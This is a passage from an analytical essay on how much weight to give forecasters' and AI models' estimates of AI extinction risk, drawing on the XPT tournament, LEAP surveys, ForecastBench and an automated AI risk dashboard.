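The result depends heavily on S. With an S of 0.5, an endless record narrows the range to between 1.9% and 12%. With an S of 2, the range is 0.1% to 73%. Tetlock's long-range study gives a rough idea of how much bias can vary. At 25 years, forecasters overstated the chance of new nuclear powers by about six percentage points on average (0.5 in log-odds) and understated the chance of border changes by about three (0.2 in log-odds). These are averages over many people on two neighbouring subjects, so one person's bias on a more unusual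 subject could easily be larger.

The same model tells a reader how far to move from her own view. Let T be the standard deviation of her uncertainty about her own estimate, in log-odds, and D that of the forecaster's bias. If their errors are independent, the reader should use

new log-odds = w × forecaster's log-odds + (1 − w) × own log-odds, with w = T²/(T² + D²)

Suppose a reader puts the risk at 0.5% and the forecaster puts it at 5%. If T and D are both 1, she should move halfway to the forecaster's estimate in log-odds, which takes her to 1.6%. With D still at 1, she should move to 3.2% if T is 2 because she has barely thought about the subject, and only to 0.8% if T is 0.5 because she has good reason to be confident.

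With T at 1, if the forecaster had no record, D would be 1.41 and the reader should move from 0.5% to 1.1%. The endless record moves her to 1.6%. So the record matters, but over half of the move to 1.6% comes from treating the forecaster as a sensible person who has considered the question, and in the model, anyone whose biases are no larger than average gets that much weight.

Dickens, for example, gives a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and he writes that the XPT experts' 3% estimate for extinction didn't change his mind. His outcome is broader, since it includes permanent harm to civilisation's potential. But if both numbers were about the same outcome and equally uncertain, he should move to about 15%. Even if he gave his own view four times the weight of theirs, he should move to 33%. He distrusts the forecasters because nobody has shown that short-range skill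 carries over to long-range questions. That makes D larger, but it also makes T larger, because he has no long-range record either.

Consulting more forecasters has limited value because averaging their estimates cancels the biases that differ from person to person but not the ones they share. People who have read the same arguments about AI probably share many biases.

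## Forecasters' record on AI and their extinction estimates

How far to trust a forecaster's estimate of AI extinction risk depends largely on how biased she is about AI in particular, and we cannot learn that from her record on politics. Her record on AI is better evidence. The most useful records come from people who have given an extinction estimate and also answered questions about AI that have since resolved, because we can check whether the more accurate of them give higher or lower estimates. The largest such record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

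### The tournament and its estimates

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts typically worked on the risks in question at universities, research laboratories or think tanks, and about 30 specialised in AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Everyone first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined teams debated the questions again and revised their forecasts. Each team wrote up its main arguments and could win prizes for good ones. Forecasts of events after 2030 would take too long to score, so for those the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's answers.

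Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for the superforecasters and the AI experts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI-caused extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
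| AI-caused catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Extinction here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Dividing each group's median extinction estimate by its median catastrophe estimate suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes by 2100 to end in extinction, while experts expected 25%. So the eightfold gap between the superforecasters' extinction estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3% comes mostly from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

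Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

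A more charitable explanation for that pattern is that these forecasters think AI will become dangerous only above a certain level of ability. Someone with that view should give ordinary forecasts for the years before AI reaches that level and alarming ones for the years after. We can't tell from the tournament which explanation is right.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy when each expert was judged on her own field. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from luck. Superforecasters and experts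 both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

On AI the groups were not equal. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
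| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts came closer on all four questions. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models would improve. If we treat them as a single question about that, the ratio is only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The right figure is probably in between.

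On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among experts to expect rapid progress in their own subject.

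Neither group's individual members did better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a great deal. It is also no help in estimating extinction risk, because it would always give a probability of zero.

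The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. This gain doesn't help a reader choose between the extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%, because both are already medians.

### Accuracy and worry

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants with good records were on both sides, so a reader who followed the calibration argument and trusted only the more accurate participants would have had no clear reason to move towards either the low estimates or the high ones.

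The result does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-range risk. Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, and noise in the scores pushes any correlation towards zero. Suppose that 30% of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. If skill had a true correlation of 0.25 with the extinction estimate, the expected correlation in the data would be

0.25 × √0.3 ≈ 0.14

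With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant, so the institute would miss this one more often than not. Yet it could matter a good deal. If participants' estimates had a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the odds given by the most and least skilled quarters would differ by a factor of about 3.5. Under these assumptions, the institute could reliably detect only a true correlation of about 0.4 or more.

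A correlation also measures only whether more skilled forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates. Suppose the best estimate is 1%, and skilled forecasters all give estimates between 0.5% and 2%, while unskilled ones give anything from 0.01% to 50%. The correlation between skill and the estimate would be about zero, though skill would be very informative. To rule this out, we would need to know whether accurate forecasters' estimates vary less. The wide range within Samotsvety, from 3% to 91.5% for AI takeover, suggests that they don't.

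The finding by Karger and colleagues suggests another reason why forecasters' records don't correlate with their extinction estimates. If the people most worried about AI differ from everyone else only in their long-range forecasts, even a large number of questions that resolve within three years would show little difference between the two groups.

The accuracy scores covered all 38 questions, most of them unrelated to AI. On the four AI results, the group with the better forecasts also gave the higher extinction estimate. But this compares only two groups on a few related questions, and people who expect rapid AI progress might both score well on such questions and worry more about extinction. A larger batch of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave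 this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### AI forecasts since the tournament

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after 2022. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Their co-authors include Tetlock and Narayanan, the latter of whom made the best-known case for demanding a track record.

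The median LEAP expert expected AI systems to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of the experts expected scores of 90% or more by then. The score reached 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer who is also on the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

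Todd's August 2025 forecasts were more bullish than most, but he expected AI systems to score only 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. They reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro a year early. Superforecasters expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

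Most of these comparisons use a forecaster's single best guess, so they show the direction of the errors but not how well calibrated anyone was. Even a good forecaster's medians should turn out too low half the time, but here unusually many were too low together.

The clearest case where people gave probabilities is about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one. Only one had been solved when the forecasters below gave their answers.

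| Forecasters | When they answered | Forecast for AI and a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | median date for solving such a problem around 2054 |
| LEAP experts, median | August–September 2025 | 60% by 2040, solving one or substantially helping |
| Todd | August 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| Top human and AI forecasters | summer 2026 | 5% during 2026 |

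In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that AI-assisted work has produced solutions to several of the Millennium Prize problems.

The LEAP experts gave the event a 60% chance of happening by 2040, and it happened within about a year of the survey. They thought it more likely than not, but if the chance is the same every year, their forecast implies only about a 6% chance each year. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

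The 5% forecast comes from *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, where Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. Any single miss is consistent with their view, because one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. A dozen low forecasts may also reflect one mistake about the overall pace of progress, as with the twenty AI milestones in the previous section.

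However, that excuse works best for forecasters who get no feedback between forecasts, and these forecasters had plenty. By 2025 it was clear that the XPT forecasts of 2022 had been too low, yet new forecasts were too low again. Todd says that in early 2025 he was unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

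The XPT's extinction estimates have had no such revision. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and good forecasters might give an estimate other than 0.38% today.

Some LEAP results can be mistaken for probabilities. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Respondents had in fact predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. That share is not a probability, since someone could be 90% sure that it will be 23%. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the error.

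### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who already expected AI to advance quickly have done better. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, predicted how AI would progress by the end of 2025.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
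| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The first column is slightly misleading because OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the scores while the survey was still open, including the FrontierMath score, which rose to 24%. The median forecast for FrontierMath was still almost exactly right. But the forecasters were off by a factor of nearly two on revenue, even though they were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone.

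Four questions in the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models in cybersecurity, in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in persuasion, and in autonomous action. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its ratings during the year, so that question had no outcome. OpenAI raised the other three ratings, for which the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for weapons and 65% for autonomous action. If those forecasts were right and the questions were independent, there was about a 12% chance that all three ratings would rise, so we can't conclude much from the result. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters particularly underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biological weapons, and cites another study in which superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake.

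These forecasters were also much more worried than the XPT's superforecasters. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Their accuracy on benchmarks is not enough reason to trust their view of this risk. As in the XPT, accuracy on the scored questions did not distinguish between rival views about the future, since people in the survey who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

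*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made much bolder predictions in a scenario where AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, assessed its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and with more data they raised this to about 75% in July.

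They also overestimated some measures and underestimated others. They predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. By September 2026, even this scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd reports that it projected $38 billion for the largest AI company when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

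The scenario doesn't attach a probability to each event, so it can't be scored for calibration. But Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, also took part in the 2025 survey. Out of 413 people, Vollmer placed 10th, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. All three did worst on a question where they overestimated the pace of progress, so people with strong records on AI can err in the opposite direction from the superforecasters.

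AI company leaders have also predicted AI progress well. Todd reckons that anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have done pretty well. But company leaders see unreleased models and decide what to build next, which helps them predict what AI will soon be able to do and helps them much less in judging whether it will kill everyone. Their record on AI progress alone is therefore not enough reason to give a lot of weight to Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

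### From an error about progress to an extinction estimate

If superforecasters expected AI to progress too slowly, their extinction estimates are probably too low, because advanced AI can't cause extinction before it exists. In a survey after the tournament, the XPT's organisers asked participants for the chance of extinction assuming very advanced AI arrives by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament estimates, which lets us estimate the size of the effect.

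| Assumption | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% |
| AI makes world output grow over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

AGI here means cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. Only 21 to 23 experts answered the survey, compared with 78 superforecasters. Its question was about "human extinction" and did not mention the threshold of 5,000 people.

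When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate rose by a factor of 4.4. Multiplying the full group's 0.38% by that factor gives about 1.7%, still only a little over half the experts' 3%.

To see where the rest of the gap comes from, split the estimate into two parts:

P(extinction) ≈ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction given AGI by 2070)

This leaves out extinction by AI in a world without AGI by 2070, which is presumably much less likely. The superforecasters' medians fit the formula if they gave AGI by 2070 about a 22% chance, since 0.22 × 1% is about 0.22%. The experts' medians fit if they gave it about 33%, since a third of 6% is 2%. These figures are rough because medians needn't combine exactly this way. The experts' extinction estimate was about nine times the superforecasters'. A factor of 1.5 comes from different views about timing, and a factor of 6 from different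 views about how dangerous AGI would be.

How much of the disagreement comes from timing and how much from danger depends on how we define advanced AI. If both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk would be 1% and the experts' would be 6%. If we use rapid economic growth instead of AGI, timing and danger each account for a factor of about 3. On either definition, much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed about when advanced AI will arrive. The experts also underestimated how fast AI would progress, so correcting only the superforecasters' estimates would be unfair.

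The correction to 1.5% assumes that AGI will arrive by 2070, which a few years of surprising benchmarks can't establish. But it may understate the effect of AGI arriving much sooner. A forecaster who imagines AGI in the 2060s is allowing 30 or 40 years for it to cause extinction before 2100, whereas AGI in 2030 would have 70. The superforecasters' answers suggest that the extra time matters, because assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. An earlier arrival would also leave less time to make AI safe, a concern some XPT teams raised about sudden progress.

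The effect was similar in the institute's 2026 expert survey, where assuming rapid progress doubled the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Correcting the assumed pace of progress therefore raises both panels' estimates by a factor of about two to four.

That calculation assumes the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction given AGI is right, but it could be too low for the same reason as their progress forecasts. Sempere suggests that forecasters may learn from short-range questions that things usually change more slowly than people think, and then apply this habit to long-range questions where it no longer works. If this habit caused both the low benchmark forecasts and the 1%, correcting the timing would fix only part of the error. The institute could look for signs of this by checking whether the participants who most underestimated benchmark progress also gave the lowest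 extinction estimates given AGI.

However, many of the XPT teams' arguments for low estimates don't depend on the pace of progress. Some teams pointed out that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from hunting them down. Others expected people to defend themselves. Solving a Millennium problem is evidence of AI's mathematical ability, but it hardly bears on whether an AI would have any reason to pursue people in remote places. Expecting slow change has also worked well for forecasters on GDP and employment so far, though it failed on benchmarks.

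### Why groups with good records disagree

Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 is far higher than the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, even allowing for the difference between the two outcomes. If only one takeover in ten killed everyone, Samotsvety's estimate would still imply a 2.5% chance of extinction, more than six times the superforecasters' figure.

Their records can't explain this, since both groups earned them on similar questions, mostly about politics. How people joined each group may explain more. Murphy and colleagues say most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Samotsvety is a small team whose members chose to work together, and about half of those who estimated AI risk had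 been deeply involved in effective altruism. Sempere, a member, warns that different groups of good short-range forecasters can have very different views of AI. He describes his team as relatively bullish about AI transforming the world, and the superforecasters in the XPT as more bearish.

Selecting people for accuracy on politics does little to constrain their views on AI, so whatever else brought a group together can determine its estimate of extinction risk. Suppose that 1,000 people have equally excellent records on politics, and that 100 of them put the risk of extinction from AI at 20% while the rest put it at 0.3%. A random sample of the thousand will almost always have a median of 0.3%. But a team of friends who enjoy discussing AI may come mostly from the hundred, and its median will then be 20%.

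This doesn't tell us which team is right. People might become interested in AI because they are already worried about it, which would make the team of friends a biased sample. Or they might become worried by studying AI, which would make that team the better informed. Samotsvety's lower average of 14% among members less involved in effective altruism fits both explanations.

Experts' estimates may also depend on which experts are surveyed. In the XPT, the AI experts' extinction estimate was eight times the superforecasters', but LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agree, though the experts expect somewhat more progress. LEAP's first surveys asked about capabilities and social effects, not extinction, but its experts are also a different group. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff at AI companies, whereas the XPT's experts typically worked on existential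 risks, and people who choose that work probably consider the risks serious to begin with. In 2026, the experts whom the institute surveyed about AI catastrophe gave a median of 5% by 2100, well below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI had progressed faster in those four years than almost anyone had expected.

Someone who wants to rely on good records therefore has to decide which records count. If she chooses accuracy on politics, she could use the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or Samotsvety's, which is much higher. If she chooses accuracy on AI benchmarks, she would turn to the readers of an AI newsletter, most of whom put the probability of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Averaging all the groups would avoid the choice, but the result would depend on how many groups of each kind happened to publish an estimate.

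### Predicting capabilities and predicting politics

Even an excellent record on AI may cover only some of the factors that determine whether AI causes extinction. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best reputations for predicting AI earned them on technical questions, mostly by taking trends on graphs seriously when the implications sounded like science fiction. But governments, the public, and US-China relations will increasingly shape what happens with AI, and trends on graphs are little help in predicting those.

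Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021. He correctly predicted that text predictors would turn into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then into agents. He was also about right on how much computing power the largest training run in 2024 would use. But he expected a surge in AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines and AI systems that changed people's political views, and none of these happened to the extent he predicted. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by the middle of 2026, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete independently.

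Two forecasts with an author in common are a small sample, and most of these claims came without probabilities. Still, the survey that Epoch AI reviewed gives some independent support. Its participants forecast most benchmarks well, but they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

If Nardo is right, forecasting skill does not transfer even from one question about AI to another. The chance of extinction depends partly on how people respond to the danger, for example whether governments slow development after a serious accident or race ahead. Accuracy about benchmarks does not show that a forecaster can predict those responses.

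The superforecasters do have a record on politics, so they could estimate how governments will respond if very advanced AI systems arrive, while forecasters with a good record on AI estimate when that will happen. Somebody would still have to estimate how likely those systems are to turn against people and succeed in killing everyone. Nardo credits the successful AI forecasters with predicting misalignment by conceptual reasoning, but the successes listed from Kokotajlo's essay are about capabilities, revenue, computing power and how companies handle their chatbots. Neither group has a scored record on the danger itself, and differing estimates of it account for a factor of three to six in the disagreement between the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

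## AI systems as forecasters of catastrophe

Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked leading language models every week for the probability of various catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. It cites how accurate AI systems have become on ordinary forecasting questions as a reason to take the answers seriously. This applies the calibration argument to machine forecasters. Language models can answer far more questions than a person can, which helps with some of the argument's weaknesses. But they were also trained on what people have published about AI risk, and they are examples of the technology whose risk they are estimating.

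### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The models' record comes mainly from ForecastBench, a test the institute runs for AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software writes from templates and public data on things like share prices and armed conflicts. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On the main leaderboard, entrants may search the web, train their models further and combine several models.

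Superforecasters took part only once. In July 2024, 39 of them answered one set of questions, and AI systems have answered different ones since, so ForecastBench has to adjust the Brier scores for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the score that the market's own price would have earned:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 57 of the market questions from 2024 have resolved. On those questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. Subtracting the market's score from the superforecasters' gives −0.017, and a negative result means that the forecaster beat the market.

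In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines several models' forecasts, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values from 0.14 to 0.41, which are consistent with equal accuracy but also with a modest difference.

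In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the human scores are two years old. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could be answered mostly from data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a worry from a participant in one of the institute's surveys that, because new AI systems enter every two weeks, one will sooner or later beat the human score by chance. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with 2024 gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

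Metaculus gives professional forecasters and bots the same new questions, so its comparison doesn't depend on old human scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual rankings, professionals still held the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

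Good Judgment says Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but isn't now. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus contest in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

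On short-range questions, the best AI systems are probably about as accurate as the best people. But these questions have very short horizons. All 297 questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved within about five months of its start.

### How much of the score comes from market prices

ForecastBench's prompts for market questions include the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a model can do fairly well by repeating it. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It says nobody has checked whether the top systems' forecasts also follow the prices this closely.

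Dominus's analysis partly answers this. ForecastBench converts the adjusted scores to an index on which higher is better, and Dominus used the index to work out the score a forecaster would get by copying.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who repeats the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| The institute's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
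| The same models without the price | 51.5 |
| Anyone who always says 50% | 50 |

Copying the market prices in the prompts can't by itself explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters saw those prices too, so comparing Cassi with them is fair in this respect. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the prices. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. It found that 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. This comparison puts the entries at a slight disadvantage, because the price on the due date was ten days newer than the one in the prompts.

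The low score without the market price is worrying for an extinction estimate, because no market can supply a useful price for human extinction when nobody could collect on the bet. The score of 51.5 probably understates what the best AI forecasters could do unaided, since the baseline models lack the top systems' tools. But a model's good score on market questions may come largely from other people's forecasts. For extinction, the only such forecasts are published estimates, and it is unclear whether those are reliable.

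### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes AI models' forecasts of catastrophe on a dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). At launch, the dashboard used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute chose them by their scores on an index of general AI capability. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

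On 10 September 2026, the models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.01% within 12 months and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the figures were 0.04% and 19%. AI therefore seems to account for about two-thirds of the models' estimated risk over this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's human experts gave a 10% probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, with AI accounting for about half of that.

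AIRO also covers smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Some horizons are as short as six months, so those forecasts can be scored fairly soon. The launch white paper adds forecasts that assume particular policies, and the institute calls these forecasts preliminary.

The institute begins its case for trusting these numbers with ForecastBench. It says the July result gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be state of the art, and it presents automated forecasts as a supplement to asking people. These claims are modest, but the forecasting record comes from different systems than the ones AIRO uses. The systems the institute named in July came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, and Cassi's was built for forecasting. AIRO's models come from other companies, and the institute chose them for general ability.

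This may not matter for long, because Alexander thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. But AIRO is meant to use the most capable models available, and the newest forecasters on the dashboard will often have the shortest records, since a new system has to wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard.

### What a machine's record can add

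A model can answer enough questions to test even its very small probabilities. To show that AIRO's 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 is too high, we would need about 640 independent forecasts at that level with no event, and a model could make them in a day. But someone would have to write questions about that many unrelated rare events, all of them in the future or too recent to be in the model's training data.

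ForecastBench already has some suitable questions. Dominus analysed more than 3,000 resolved market questions, and about half had a market price within five points of 0% or 100%. Researchers could use these roughly 1,500 questions to check a model's most confident forecasts directly. The model would have to answer without seeing the price, because otherwise the check would mostly measure the market's calibration.

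A machine's method is also easier to specify than a person's. Höltgen found it hard to treat a human forecaster as a stable function from facts to probabilities. A model with fixed weights and instructions comes closer to being one, though its answers still vary between runs. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the same question five times at each available reasoning setting. Nearly half the variation among single answers came from differences between runs of the same model at the same setting. Averaging the five runs removed most of this noise.

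An AI forecaster could make enough forecasts of about 0.5% to check them against how often the events happen, a record no person will ever have. That record would show whether the model estimates small probabilities well in general, but not whether it is biased about AI.

### Training text and shared errors

Kauk asked models without web access for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no date specified. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers had answered the same question in 2023 with a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

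Agreement among the 241 AI forecasters is less impressive than it would be if they had reached their answers separately, because they learned from much of the same text, including surveys of experts on this question. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, which could be because the models were mostly recalling a number or because the estimates were well founded.

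AIRO's models do their own research, but a web search on AI risk will turn up the same published estimates they might otherwise recall. The models' medians are also close to those of the XPT's AI experts in 2022.

| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's four models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
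| AI experts in the XPT, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The match could easily be a coincidence, since people have published many estimates and some were bound to be close. The individual models also disagreed, with forecasts for 2050 from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). But if a model took its estimate from human experts, its own forecasting record would add little to the experts' record. The institute could get some evidence on this by blocking searches for published estimates and checking whether the forecasts change.

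Shared errors also limit what we gain from asking several models. If n forecasters' errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent ones and 241 models are worth 2.0. With a correlation of 0.8, even 241 models are worth only 1.25. Nobody knows the correlation for extinction estimates, and we can't infer it from how closely the models agree, since they would also agree if they were all right.

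### Forecasting AI with AI

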